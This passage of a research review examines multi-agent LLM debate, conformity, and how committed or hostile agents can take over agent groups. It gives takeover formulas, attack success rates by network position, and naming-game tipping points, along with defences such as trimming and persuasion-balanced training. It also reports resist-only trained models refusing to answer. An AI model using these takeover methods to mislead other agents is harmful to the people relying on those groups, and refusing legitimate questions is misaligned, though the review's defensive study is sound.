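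To measure how much a bias towards the truth would help, the researchers made any agent that gave the right answer keep it. This raised Qwen's average accuracy to between 82% and 84%. Because this rule requires already knowing the right answer, they also tried two rules based on the majority's answer. Under one, agents that agreed with the majority kept their answers. Under the other, each agent adopted the majority's answer with a probability of 30%. Both rules improved on ordinary debate, but neither got above 76.3%, slightly below the 76.9% scored by the vote taken beforehand.

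The newer models that Batra and colleagues tested did slightly better. Three rounds of debate beat the initial vote by 1.2 percentage points for Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 4 E4B, and by an inconclusive 0.5 points for Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers compared accuracy only on questions where a program could read every agent's answer. Unreadable answers were most common before the debate, so counting them as wrong would have understated the initial vote's accuracy.

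This small gain came with the increase in unanimous wrong answers mentioned earlier, so a developer who has a person check only the questions agents disagree on would miss more errors.

The gain from debate may also depend on the model. *When Debate Helps* (2026) reports that debate hardly improved on a vote for Qwen2.5 3B but stayed ahead of the vote across rounds for the newer Qwen3 4B. The models in all these comparisons were small, and current frontier models might judge one another's arguments better.

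### Separating discussion from second thoughts

Part of any gain from debate may come from answering twice. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) separated this effect from the influence of peers, using five copies of GPT-4o and 4,900 multiple-choice questions. The copies disagreed on 1,048 questions. On nearly all of those, each copy answered again under three separate conditions: without seeing its peers' answers, seeing only their answers, and seeing their answers with reasoning.

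| Condition | Average agent on contested questions | Majority vote on all questions | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answers | 36.9% | 76.22% | 3,500 |
| Reconsidering alone | 42.2% | 77.35% | 4,469 |
| Seeing peers' answers | 44.5% | 77.18% | 4,522 |
| Seeing peers' answers and reasoning | 45.9% | 77.35% | 7,019 |

The full exchange scored 1.1 points higher than the first vote, about the same gain as debate produced for two of the models in the experiment by Batra and colleagues. But the agents gained just as much by reconsidering alone, with a third fewer tokens. Adding peers' answers and reasoning changed the majority from wrong to right on 107 questions and from right to wrong on another 107. The 95% interval for the difference between the full exchange and reconsidering alone is −0.59 to +0.59 points, so a large benefit from discussion is unlikely in this setting.

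Individual agents still became more accurate after seeing their peers' answers. Many must have switched to a majority answer that was already right, which raises the agents' average accuracy without changing the result of the vote.

The experiment also shows how strongly copies share errors. A single agent answered 75.1% of the questions correctly, and a vote among five copies raised that to only 76.2%. On yes-or-no questions, a majority vote among five agents with the same accuracy but independent errors would be right about 90% of the time. Hao and colleagues ran the copies at a temperature of zero, which removes nearly all randomness from their answers, so there was little disagreement for a vote or a discussion to resolve.

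Agents changed 37% of their answers to contested questions even when they reconsidered alone, so counting every change as persuasion would overstate the influence of peers. Among agents that kept their answer when alone, 29% switched to a peer's answer when they saw only what their peers had chosen. Treating every such agreement as progress would overstate the value of that influence, since only 349 of the 960 switches went from wrong to right, while 295 went from right to wrong and 316 from one wrong answer to another.

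### When a correct minority prevails

Discussion can beat a vote only if it overturns more wrong majorities than right ones. Suppose three independent agents answer a yes-or-no question, each with probability p of being right. They split two to one for the right answer with probability 3p²(1 − p), and two to one for the wrong answer with probability 3p(1 − p)². The first split is p/(1 − p) times as likely as the second. For discussion to help, a right dissenter must therefore be more than p/(1 − p) times as likely to prevail as a wrong one.

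At an accuracy of 60%, this means 1.5 times as often. At 90%, it means nine times as often, because right majorities are then much more common than wrong ones. Accurate agents therefore need to be much more discerning in discussion than inaccurate ones for discussion to be worthwhile.

Hao and colleagues measured how agents respond to minorities by giving each agent four peers whose answers the researchers had chosen. Agents were right 5.6% of the time when no peer was right, only 14.0% with one right peer, 61.2% with two and 89.2% with three. An agent that copied a random peer would have been right 25%, 50% and 75% of the time with one, two and three right peers, so these agents sided with the majority more often than random copying would. When the peers were evenly split, the agents leaned slightly towards the right answer.

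The most favourable results for discussion come from logic puzzles. In *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, Wu, Li and Li (2025) asked teams, usually of three agents, to work out which characters in a puzzle always lie, which always tell the truth, and which may do either. The agents debated one character at a time and solved the whole puzzle again after each debate. A vote on each character decided the final answer.

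On puzzles with four characters, the group's accuracy rose from 17% in the initial vote to 69% after the debate. With eight characters, it rose from 3% to 36%. The initial vote was an unusually weak baseline, because the average agent alone had solved 35% of the four-character puzzles, twice as many as the vote. Most of the teams mixed strong and weak models, and since a vote counts all agents equally, two weak agents could outvote a strong one. In a debate, a strong agent can show the others why they are wrong, and a solution to a logic puzzle is easy to check once someone has explained it.

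The debate also gave the agents many more attempts at each puzzle, and Wu and colleagues did not test how much the agents would have improved by reconsidering alone. In addition, a stronger model, GPT-5, broke any ties after reading the whole debate. The improvement is much too large to dismiss, but we don't know how much of it came from the exchange of arguments.

How often agents escaped a wrong majority depended heavily on the model. When Gemini 2.5 Flash started a debate in a wrong majority, it ended with the right answer 34.4% of the time. The rate was 30.0% for GPT-5 mini and only 3.6% for the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in one of its teams. Some of these debates may have had no dissenter with the right answer. Agents that started in a right majority stayed right more than 97% of the time.

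Suppose that when one agent in a group of three disagrees with the other two, it wins them over 30% of the time if it is right and 3% of the time if it is wrong. If each agent is right 60% of the time, discussion raises the group's accuracy from 65%, the result of a majority vote taken beforehand, to 72%. If right dissenters succeed only 3.6% of the time, accuracy falls very slightly. Majorities are right more often than wrong, so discussion then overturns slightly more right majorities than wrong ones.

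Wu and colleagues found that teams rarely overturned a wrong majority, but when they did, it contributed more to final accuracy than any other kind of change, especially on the harder puzzles. Teams also did better when they started without a clear majority on some character. Another model, DeepSeek R1, rated the soundness of the agents' arguments, and agents that followed the highly rated ones were right over 90% of the time. However, DeepSeek was given the correct solution and may have rated arguments partly by whether they led to it, which weakens this last result.

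### How much weight agents should give themselves

A vote and a discussion can also differ by degrees, depending on how much weight each agent gives to its own answer. Han, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, varied this weight among seven agents that judged whether 448 claims from the fact-checking site Snopes were true. Each agent gave a verdict y (0 for true, 1 for false) and a confidence p. A program then combined these with its neighbours' verdicts into a score:

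s = [αpᵢyᵢ + (1 − α)(the sum of pⱼyⱼ over its neighbours)] / [αpᵢ + (1 − α)(the sum of pⱼ over its neighbours)]

The agent's verdict became "false" if s was at least 0.5 and "true" otherwise. The self-weight α ranged from 0, where only the neighbours counted, to 1, where only the agent's own verdict counted. In a star or a three-level hierarchy, the agent at the top decided after one round. In the other networks, the agents continued until they agreed or had completed ten rounds. The table gives the accuracy of the group's decision, averaged over GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B.

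| Network | α = 0 | α = 0.25 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.75 | α = 1 | No rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star | 67% | 74% | 76% | 81% | 77% | 70% |
| Hierarchy | 68% | 72% | 75% | 77% | 74% | 70% |
| 2 neighbours each | 68% | 71% | 73% | 77% | 76% | 70% |
| 3 neighbours each | 69% | 72% | 75% | 80% | 78% | 72% |
| 4 neighbours each | 70% | 72% | 78% | 81% | 80% | 73% |
| 5 neighbours each | 69% | 75% | 79% | 81% | 79% | 74% |
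| 6 neighbours each (everyone) | 72% | 77% | 79% | 82% | 80% | 75% |

A self-weight of 0.75 gave the highest accuracy for every model on every network. The inertia it produces depends on the number of neighbours, because the rule adds up their weights. If all agents are equally confident, an agent with self-weight α and m neighbours has an inertia of α/[α + (1 − α)m]. A self-weight of 0.75 therefore gives an inertia of 0.60 with two neighbours and 0.33 with six. In a fully connected group of seven equally confident agents, an agent with this self-weight changes its verdict only if at least five of the other six disagree with it.

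The star can be used to check these results, because its six outer agents read no other agents, so the hub's self-weight cannot have affected them. Yet their average accuracy was 63% in the runs with a self-weight of 0, 76% in those with 0.75 and 73% in those with 1. The hub was four to five points more accurate than the outer agents at every setting. Nearly all of the apparent benefit of the best self-weight in the star therefore comes from agents it could not influence. Similar unexplained differences between runs may also explain the results in the other rows.

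Han and colleagues call agents with a self-weight of 1 fully independent, but the instructions still showed these agents their neighbours' verdicts and reasons. When every agent could read every other, they became unanimous after about three rounds, which is unlikely for independent agents. The results for self-weights of 0.75 and 1 differed by at most five points for any model, while the standard errors ranged up to nine. The experiment fits the view that agents should lean towards their own judgement, but it does not establish the best self-weight.

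In a star network, the group's decision depended more on the hub's ability than on which agents were connected to it. With three GPT-4o and three GPT-3.5 agents around it, a GPT-4o hub was right 82% of the time and a GPT-3.5 hub 77%. In the other networks, groups of GPT-4o agents made more confident errors when the agents had more neighbours and gave their own views less weight.

### Majority-following in groups of up to 1,000

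Experiments on groups of five or seven agents are weak evidence about what happens when hundreds interact. In *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024; later version in *Science Advances*, 2026) studied groups of up to 1,000. They randomly gave each agent one of two arbitrary options, then repeatedly picked one agent, showed it everyone else's current choice, and asked it to choose again. They did not tell the agents to agree, and neither option was better.

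Let m be the lead of option A, the share of agents that hold it minus the share that hold B. For nearly all the models, the probability of choosing A was close to

P(m) = ½[tanh(βm) + 1]

where β, the majority force, measures how strongly an agent follows the majority. Physicists use the same formula for magnets, in which each atom tends to line up with the rest. If 60% of agents hold A, the lead is 0.2. An agent with a β of 3 then chooses A 77% of the time, one with a β of 1 about 60%, and one with a β of 0.5 only 55%.

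When the lead is small, an agent with a β of 1 chooses A about as often as if it had copied an agent at random, so the lead neither grows nor shrinks on average. This is the neutral case that Choi and colleagues describe. The majority tends to grow when β is above 1, and random choices gradually erase it when β is below 1.

Larger groups need a stronger force, β, to reach complete agreement. Even when everyone holds A, each agent picks B with probability of about e^(−2β). Agreement can last only if the expected number of agents picking B at any time is below one, so β must exceed roughly half the natural logarithm of the group's size. The threshold is about 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000.

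Most models also followed the majority less closely as the group grew, so groups above a certain size, which varied by model, rarely reached agreement. *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (Öz, 2026) reports limits of about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents still agreed in groups of 1,000, the largest size tested. These models are now old, and more capable models generally had higher limits, so current models may well agree in larger groups.

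*Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) traces the limit to how well agents read a long list of opinions. They recognised a 75% majority at every group size, but became worse at noticing a narrow one as the list grew. When De Marzo and colleagues asked the agents only to count the opinions, they found no major difference between models or list lengths. The models could apparently count but did not do so reliably when they had to choose an opinion. If so, showing agents the totals should let much larger groups agree.

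The study could not measure accuracy because there was no right answer, but its formula suggests what would happen if there were one. A large group with a strong majority force nearly always ends up with the option that had a clear lead at the start. If 1,000 independent first opinions are each right 60% of the time, everyone almost certainly finishes with the right answer, but if they are each right 45% of the time, everyone almost certainly finishes with the wrong one.

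In both cases, a vote on the first opinions would have given the same result, and a program would only have had to count 1,000 opinions. In discussion, the 1,000 agents read about ten million opinions in total if each revises its choice ten times, which was the average in the study's shorter runs.

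## How few stubborn or hostile agents can take over a group?

Agents that follow the majority usually settle on whichever option had an early lead, but a few committed agents, who refuse to follow, can change the outcome. If the other agents simply average the opinions they hear, one committed agent can eventually take over the group. If the others are anchored, or respond only to a clear majority, the number needed depends on where the committed agents are in the network, what they insist on and how the others respond. Published estimates range from a single agent to the whole group.

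### One attacker in three positions

Abedini and colleagues compare an attacker at the hub of a star network, in a fully connected group, and at an outer position of a star, which they call a leaf. The attacker never changes its opinion, and all honest agents are equally anchored. Let ψ (1 − φ in the earlier notation) be the pull of other agents' opinions on an honest agent once opinions have settled. Let w be the share of an honest agent's attention to others that goes to the attacker.

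An attacker at the hub is the only agent the others read, so its share of each honest agent's final opinion is simply ψ. In a fully connected group, honest agents also read one another, and those peers have already absorbed some of the attacker's opinion. If m is the attacker's share of the average honest opinion, then m = ψ[w + (1 − w)m], which gives

m = ψw/[1 − ψ(1 − w)]

A leaf attacker has to work through an honest hub. If its share of the hub's opinion is c, its share of every other outer agent's opinion is ψc. The hub hears the attacker with weight w and those agents with weight 1 − w, so c = ψ[w + (1 − w)ψc], or

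c = ψw/[1 − ψ²(1 − w)]

The attacker's influence weight is its share of the average of all N final opinions, including its own:

- Hub: [1 + (N − 1)ψ]/N
- Fully connected: [1 + (N − 1)m]/N
- Leaf: [1 + c + (N − 2)ψc]/N

In an example group of six agents, one is the attacker, ψ is 0.8, and each honest agent divides its attention equally among the agents it reads. This makes w 1/5 in the fully connected group and for a hub that reads a leaf attacker. The attacker's influence weight is 0.83 at the hub, 0.54 in the fully connected group and 0.40 at a leaf. These weights include the attacker's own unchanging opinion. The attacker's share of the honest agents' average opinion is 0.80, 0.44 and 0.28, respectively.

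The next table shows what happens as honest agents join, with the same ψ and equal attention.

| Agents, including one attacker | Hub | Fully connected | Leaf |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.68 | 0.55 |
| 6 | 0.83 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| 8 | 0.83 | 0.44 | 0.31 |
| 101 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.03 |

Adding members to a group reduces the influence of an attacker that has to compete for attention, but it barely affects an attacker at the hub, because each new member also reads only that attacker.

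Abedini and colleagues say that an attacker has taken over when its influence weight exceeds one half. This happens under the following conditions:

- Hub: ψ > (N − 2)/[2(N − 1)]
- Fully connected: w > (N − 2)(1 − ψ)/(Nψ)
- Leaf: w > (N − 2)(1 − ψ²)/[2ψ + (N − 2)ψ²]

With six agents, an attacker at the hub takes over if ψ is above 0.4. If ψ is 0.8, an attacker in a fully connected group needs more than 17% of the others' attention, and an attacker at a leaf needs more than 35% of the hub's. If attention is split equally, either attacker gets 20%, which is enough in the fully connected group but not at a leaf. In a very large group, an attacker at the hub needs ψ to be above 0.5, and the attention thresholds rise to 25% in a fully connected group and 56% at a leaf.

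Adding honest agents therefore works only if the attacker's share of attention falls as the group grows. An attacker persuasive enough to keep 20% of everyone's attention would retain 44% of the influence in a fully connected group of any size. Making honest agents less receptive reduces the attacker's influence in every position. If ψ drops from 0.8 to 0.4 in the group of six, the attacker's influence weight falls to 0.50 at the hub, 0.26 in the fully connected group and 0.21 at a leaf.

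### Attacks on real models

Abedini and colleagues tested these predictions with the same six models and two tasks as in their Friedkin–Johnsen fits. They used 100 questions from CommonsenseQA and 100 from ToolBench, which tests the choice of software tools. In each group, they gave one agent a randomly chosen wrong answer and told it to defend that answer for ten rounds.

The researchers counted only questions that every honest agent got right by the last round when there was no attacker. Attack success is the share of honest agents on those questions that started with the right answer and ended with a wrong one. In groups of six, attack success averaged 65% for a hub attacker, 33% in fully connected groups and 24% for a leaf attacker, across models, tasks and four styles of honest agent. The formulas predict this order, and it held across the model families.

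These rates are high for questions the agents would otherwise have got right, but they measure how often individual agents gave in, not how often the group reached a wrong decision. A rate of 33% could mean that all five honest agents gave in on a third of the questions, in which case a majority vote would fail on those questions. It could also mean that one or two agents gave in on each question, and a majority vote would then still mostly give the right answer.

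Attack success varied greatly by model. When the honest agents were told to be moderately stubborn and persuasive, average attack success across the three positions was 49% for Ministral 3 14B, the smallest model, about 20% for Qwen3 235B and GPT-5 mini, and about 10% for MiniMax-M2.5 and gpt-oss-120b. Telling honest agents to be more stubborn and persuasive generally reduced attack success, but it had little effect for Ministral, which did not reliably follow its assigned style. Increasing the group from four agents to eight also reduced attack success in most cases, but least when the attacker was at the hub, again as the formulas predict.

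### Minorities that prevent agreement

In the simulations of 10,000 agents in *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, committed agents had far less influence. Making up to 10% of the agents committed changed the average final opinion by at most 0.15. If the other agents had instead followed the DeGroot rule and given half their weight to the one neighbour they read each round, their average opinion would have moved 79% of the way to the committed agents' opinion over the 30 rounds.

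The committed agents made agreement rarer. Dhayalkar counted a run as a consensus if the standard deviation of final opinions was below 0.12. With 10% of agents committed, the share of such runs fell from 91% to 17% for Qwen 3B and from 100% to 0% for Llama 3.1 8B, but only from 100% to 83% for Gemma 3 4B.

Some of this fall may come from how consensus is defined. If 10% of agents hold an opinion of 0.95 and all the others hold the same opinion m, the standard deviation is 0.3 × (0.95 − m), which exceeds 0.12 whenever m is below 0.55. So if the calculation included the committed agents, a group whose other members all agreed that a myth was false would count as divided. This probably doesn't explain the whole fall, since none of Llama's runs reached consensus even on the true claim, where its groups otherwise ended with high probabilities.

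Dhayalkar also fixed the committed agents at a probability of 0.95, the "true" end of the scale, for every claim, so they were right about the true claim and wrong about the two myths. No simulation tested committed agents that insisted a true claim was false. The two smallest Qwen models drifted to about 0.9 on their own, which left committed agents at 0.95 little room to move them.

Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer found a similar pattern with real agents in *Can AI Agents Agree?* (2026). They added one to four hostile agents to a group of eight honest Qwen3 14B agents. The group rarely agreed on a corrupted value, but it often failed to agree at all. Groups without hostile agents also frequently ran out of rounds before agreeing, so the hostile agents worsened an existing problem. The experiment tested only one hostile strategy.

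A third result, from *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents*, showed no sudden takeover. As the share of committed agents in groups of 20 rose from 5% to 40%, the majority's average opinion moved steadily towards theirs on all four models. The majority had a prior strength κ of 4, which corresponds to a φ of 0.55. Under the update rule, the committed agents' weight in the majority's final opinion should then rise from about 4% to about a quarter.

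This smoothness comes from the built-in averaging rule, under which a small increase in the committed share can only cause a small change in the outcome. As Akbar and colleagues point out, the rule makes a tipping point impossible, so we can't learn from the experiment whether LLMs that revise their own opinions have one.

### Tipping points in naming games

A tipping point can arise when agents must choose one option and cannot settle in between. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) looked for one in the naming game. In each step, two randomly chosen agents each pick a name without seeing the other's choice. Both gain 100 points if the names match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent sees only its own recent interactions, usually the last five, and does not know it belongs to a larger group. Groups of 24 still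 came to use a single name.

The researchers then started groups in full agreement on one of two names and added agents that always used the other. The critical mass, the smallest number of these committed agents that converts the whole group, depended on which name the group was already using. The "strong" name is the one that groups of that model more often settled on when they started without an agreed name.

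| Model | Group size | Committed agents needed to overturn the strong name | Committed agents needed to overturn the weak name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |
| Llama 3 70B | 48 | 6 (13%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |

Llama 3.1 groups abandoned the weak name without any committed agents. The models showed no significant preference between the two names on their first move, so testing one agent before it had interacted with others would not have revealed this fragility. The counts are rough because they come from three to ten runs each, mostly with a limit of 30 rounds. Smaller minorities might have succeeded with more time.

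A simplified game shows why a group can tip and why a slight preference changes the critical mass so much. Suppose a share p of a very large group is committed to a new name, and every other agent uses the name that most of its last five partners used. Let x be the share of ordinary agents using the new name. A random partner uses it with probability q = p + (1 − p)x, so x settles where

x = 10q³(1 − q)² + 5q⁴(1 − q) + q⁵

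The right-hand side is the chance that at least three of five partners used the new name. The tipping point is a p of about 17%. If p is 15%, x settles at about 6%, because few ordinary agents see the new name from at least three of their five partners. If p is 18%, the only solution is x = 1, because enough ordinary agents adopt the name to convert others, until everyone uses it.

If agents lean towards the new name and adopt it after hearing it from two of their last five partners, the tipping point falls to 3%. If they lean against it and adopt it only after hearing it from four of the five, the tipping point rises to 40%. These rules are much cruder than an LLM's behaviour, but they produce a range of tipping points nearly as wide as the one in the experiment.

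### Committed agents with many links

All pairs of agents were equally likely to meet in those games. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) instead placed 10,000 agents on networks. To avoid querying a model for every move, they used tables of how likely each of four LLMs is to choose each name, given its last five interactions. The names were 11 pairs of words, such as "she" and "he" or "young" and "old". They defined the critical mass as the smallest share of committed agents that converted the group in at least half of 200 runs.

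In the most unequal network, about half of the agents had four or five links and the best-connected 2.5% had between 36 and 100. The table gives the median critical mass for this network and for one with more evenly distributed links, across all models, word pairs and directions of change.

| Position of the committed agents | Unequal network | More even network |
|---|---|---|
| Hubs | 3% | 6% |
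| Random | 16% | 13% |
| Agents with few links | 35% | 15% |

The three figures for the unequal network are nearly the same when we count links instead of agents. Agents there had 8.6 links on average, and the top 2.5% had 55, so these hubs held about 16% of all link ends. The 35% of agents with the fewest links, mostly four each, also held about 16%. In all three cases, roughly one in six of the partners an ordinary agent met was committed. A takeover depends on how often agents meet the committed minority, so fewer committed agents are needed when they are hubs, which meet more agents.

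Individual cases varied widely around the medians. Passaro and colleagues found 15 cases, all with Llama 3.1 70B, in which the established word collapsed with no committed agents. In 27 others, at least 95% of the group had to be committed, and seven of those required the whole group. With committed agents placed at random, they also compared sparse and fully connected networks. The median critical mass to overturn Phi-4's preferred words was 29% in a fully connected group and 13% when each agent had four links. For Llama's preferred words, it was 24% in a fully connected group and 31% with four links.

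Neither name is correct in these games, so a group that is taken over hasn't made an error. The games also reward matching, so agents should switch to a new name once enough of their partners use it. On a factual question, the number of agents insisting on an answer is a much weaker reason to adopt it. A critical mass of 3% for names therefore doesn't mean that 3% of a group could make the rest believe something false.

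### Why the estimates conflict

Whether a takeover looks gradual or sudden depends partly on what researchers record. Suppose an outer agent in a star gives the right one of five answers a probability of 0.9 and divides the rest equally, while the hub insists on a wrong answer. The agent's probabilities shift smoothly as ψ rises, but its chosen answer flips when ψ passes about 0.47. Abedini and colleagues counted these flips. Dhayalkar averaged probabilities, as did Akbar and colleagues, and the same influence would look gradual in those averages. In the naming games, agents see each other's chosen answers, so a flip by one agent makes flips by others more likely.

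The amount of exposure also differed. In a fully connected group of six with one attacker, every honest agent reads the attacker in all ten rounds. In Dhayalkar's simulations, an agent read one neighbour per round, so it would typically have read a committed agent about three times in 30 rounds.

The model's own bias explains much of the rest. If an agent gives half its weight to a neighbour's opinion, and one neighbour in ten is committed, the committed agents close about 5% of the gap to their opinion each round. Suppose the model's bias also closes 20% of the gap to an opinion of 0.2 each round. The other agents' average opinion then settles at 0.35, a fifth of the way from 0.2 to the committed agents' 0.95. Committed agents may have to outnumber everyone else to overcome the bias, but very few can be enough when they push in the same direction as the bias, as when a single agent overturned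 Llama 3 70B's weak name.

Abedini and colleagues also let agents form their own first opinions, which probably left less drift for the attacker to overcome. To find out how many committed agents a system can withstand, a developer should therefore test both answers the model favours and answers it resists, with the attacker in the best-connected position.

### Trimmed averaging

Honest agents can limit an attacker's influence by discarding the most extreme opinions they hear. LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues (2013), in *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks*, studied a version of this rule for networks of machines. The designer first chooses F, the number of attackers to guard against. In every round, each agent then does the following:

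1. It sorts the opinions of the agents it reads.
2. It discards the F highest opinions among those above its own, or all of them if there are fewer than F. It does the same with the lowest opinions among those below its own.
3. It moves to a weighted average of its own opinion and those that remain.

Suppose four honest agents hold 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, an attacker holds 0, every agent reads all the others, and F is 1. The agent at 0.6 discards 0 and 0.8 and averages 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, so it stays at 0.6. The agent at 0.8 has no higher value to discard, so it discards only the 0 and moves to 0.65. After one round, the honest agents hold 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.65, and they eventually agree on 0.6. With ordinary averaging, all four would hold 0.52 after one round and 0.33 after three, and they would eventually converge to 0.

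The attacker still has some effect. The honest agents' initial opinions averaged 0.65, but they would agree on 0.7 if the attacker held 1 instead of 0. Making its opinion more extreme would not increase this effect, whereas it would do more damage to anchored agents. LeBlanc and colleagues prove that, in any network, honest agents' opinions stay within their initial range as long as no honest agent reads more than F attackers.

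Trimming can also prevent honest agents from agreeing. In an example from the same paper, eight agents form two groups of four. Each agent reads every member of its own group and two members of the other. Members of each group start with the same opinion, but the two groups differ. With F set to 2, each agent discards both opinions from the other group as extreme, so no agent ever changes its opinion, even though there is no attacker.

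Agreement requires at least one honest agent to read more outsiders than it can discard. LeBlanc and colleagues give an exact condition for networks with at most F attackers, each of which tells all its readers the same thing. For any two groups of agents with no members in common, either every member of one group must read at least F + 1 agents outside its own group, or at least F + 1 agents across the two groups must do so. An agent that reads F + 1 outsiders on the same side of its opinion can't discard them all, and requiring F + 1 such agents ensures that at least one is honest. Honest agents reach consensus from any starting opinions if and only if the network meets this condition.

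A fully connected group with F attackers meets the condition whenever its honest agents outnumber the attackers. A star with several outer agents fails it even when F is 1. Each outer agent reads only the hub and discards the hub's opinion whenever it differs from its own, so the outer agents keep their first opinions. This protects them from an attacker at the hub, but it also prevents an honest hub from changing their opinions.

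Engineers often use a simpler condition called r-robustness. A network is r-robust if, for any two groups with no members in common, at least one contains an agent that reads r or more agents outside its group. *Robustness of Complex Networks with Implications for Consensus and Contagion* (2012) reports that an r of 2F + 1 is enough when each honest agent reads at most F attackers. *r-Robustness and (r,s)-Robustness of Circulant Graphs* (2017) reports that the same value is also enough against a total of F attackers that tell different readers different things. *A Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches* (2022) notes that some networks with an r of only 2F fail.

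Large networks are hard to check for robustness, and sparse ones often lack it. *Competition-Based Resilience in Distributed Quadratic Optimization* (2022) compared trimming with Friedkin–Johnsen anchoring in a network where every agent had three neighbours and two agents were attackers, and anchoring did better. Anchoring limits the error on any network, though it doesn't produce full agreement, while trimming guarantees agreement only on sufficiently robust networks.

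*Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) appears to be the first work to apply trimming rules and these network conditions to LLM agents. It also adds a measure of confidence, which the agent receiving a message calculates itself, so an attacker can't gain influence by claiming to be certain.

Trimming discards the most extreme opinions, whether they come from an attacker or from the only agent that has found the answer. Suppose four honest agents hold 0.3, a fifth has correctly concluded that the probability is 0.9, and F is 1. The four discard the fifth agent's opinion in every round. The fifth discards one of the four identical opinions, averages the rest with its own and falls to 0.45, then gradually to 0.3. Ordinary averaging would have brought all five to 0.42.

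## Can agents learn to accept good reasons and resist bad ones?

Anchoring and trimming protect a group from attackers, but they also block honest corrections. An agent that accepted right answers more often than wrong ones would largely avoid this trade-off, and its developer would not have to pick one level of openness for every situation.

Suppose two agents disagree on a yes-or-no question, so exactly one of them is right. Let b be the chance that an agent switches when it is wrong, and h the chance that it switches when it is right. If the other agent is right in a share q of their disagreements, the exchange changes the agent's accuracy on those questions by

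qb − (1 − q)h

With a fixed level of openness, b equals h, and an exchange helps only if q is above one half. The partner must then be more accurate than the agent, which is why agents that are wrong more often should be more persuadable. We can call the difference b − h selectivity, which is zero when openness is fixed. A selective agent can gain even from a less accurate partner. If b is 0.8 and h is 0.2, an agent that is right in 70% of disagreements ends up right in 80% of them.

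### Beneficial and harmful persuasion

Persuasion is beneficial when it moves an agent from a wrong answer to the right one, and harmful when it does the reverse. A test of only one of these can give a perfect score to an agent that accepts every argument or rejects every argument, without distinguishing good ones from bad.

| Agent | Right answers kept | Wrong answers corrected | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
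| Never yields | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Always yields | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Yields half the time, whoever is right | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Yields to 80% of right peers and 20% of wrong ones | 80% | 80% | 80% |

Some real models come close to the first two rows. In *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, Qu, Fu and Hu (2026) showed small models the answers of six simulated peers. When all six gave the same wrong answer, Qwen2.5 7B abandoned 96% of its right answers, and when all six were right, it corrected 98% of its wrong ones. Gemma 2 9B abandoned only 18% but corrected only 5%. Neither model was selective, but a test of resistance alone would rank Gemma far above Qwen.

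Across the four models tested, peers who unanimously gave a wrong answer misled 63% of the agents that had been right, while peers who unanimously gave the right answer corrected 52% of those that had been wrong. This gap may arise partly because the questions a model gets wrong tend to be harder.

### Persuasion-Balanced Training

*Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024) introduced a way to train models both to accept good reasons and to resist bad ones. Two small models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, discussed trivia questions with known answers. Each model first answered alone, and then the two took turns replying. At every turn, the researchers generated several alternative replies under different instructions. The persuader argued from logic, emotion or its own credibility, and the listener was told either to agree or to resist.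 Each reply led to further replies, so every question produced a tree of possible conversations. A branch ended when the two models agreed or after four turns.

The researchers then gave each reply one point if its answer was right, plus the scores of all the replies that directly followed it. Suppose an agent with the right answer hears a wrong one. If it repeats its answer, and one of the two possible next replies is also right, its reply scores 1 + 1 + 0 = 2. If it accepts the wrong answer, its reply scores 0 and the conversation ends. Training should therefore favour keeping the right answer. When the agent starts out wrong and hears the right answer, the same scoring favours switching to it.

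Pairs of alternative replies with different scores became training examples, once another model had filtered out pairs that differed only in wording. The researchers balanced the number of examples in which the better reply resisted with the number in which it accepted. They trained the models first to imitate the better replies, and then with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which minimises

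−log σ(β[log(p(y₊)/p₀(y₊)) − log(p(y₋)/p₀(y₋))])

Here y₊ is the better reply and y₋ is the worse one, p is the model's current probability of giving a reply, and p₀ is its probability before this step. The constant β controls the strength of the training, and σ(z) is 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The loss falls as the better reply becomes more likely relative to the worse one.

This formula explains why one-sided training overcorrects. If resisting is the better reply in every example, a model can lower the loss by always disagreeing, regardless of who is right. Training only on acceptance likewise rewards constant agreement. The table shows how the trained models did on new conversations, half of which called for resistance and half for acceptance.

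| Training | 8B: right answers kept | 8B: wrong answers corrected | 8B: average | 70B: right answers kept | 70B: wrong answers corrected | 70B: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 59% | 43% | 55% | 62% | 58% |
| Accept-only | 28% | 57% | 43% | 42% | 66% | 54% |
| Resist-only | 55% | 19% | 37% | 51% | 14% | 32% |
| Balanced | 62% | 60% | 61% | 80% | 69% | 75% |

Balanced training raised the 70B model's selectivity from 16 to 49 percentage points, although the training conversations came from much smaller models. Resist-only training did worse than no training, partly because some of the trained models refused to answer questions. But resist-only training looked best on a separate test that measured only how often models adopted misinformation. It cut the 70B model's rate from 61% to 15%, while balanced training cut it to 23%.

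Stengel-Eskin and colleagues tried to predict when a trained model would switch answers. They could predict 96% of its choices from the probabilities it gave to its own answer and to the alternative. How confident each message sounded made no significant difference. The model had apparently learned to adopt whichever answer it found more plausible. This works because a model can often recognise a right answer that it failed to produce. But the model is judging the answers rather than the reasons given for them, and copies of one model that share an error will tend to find the same wrong answer plausible.

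### Teams of strong and weak models

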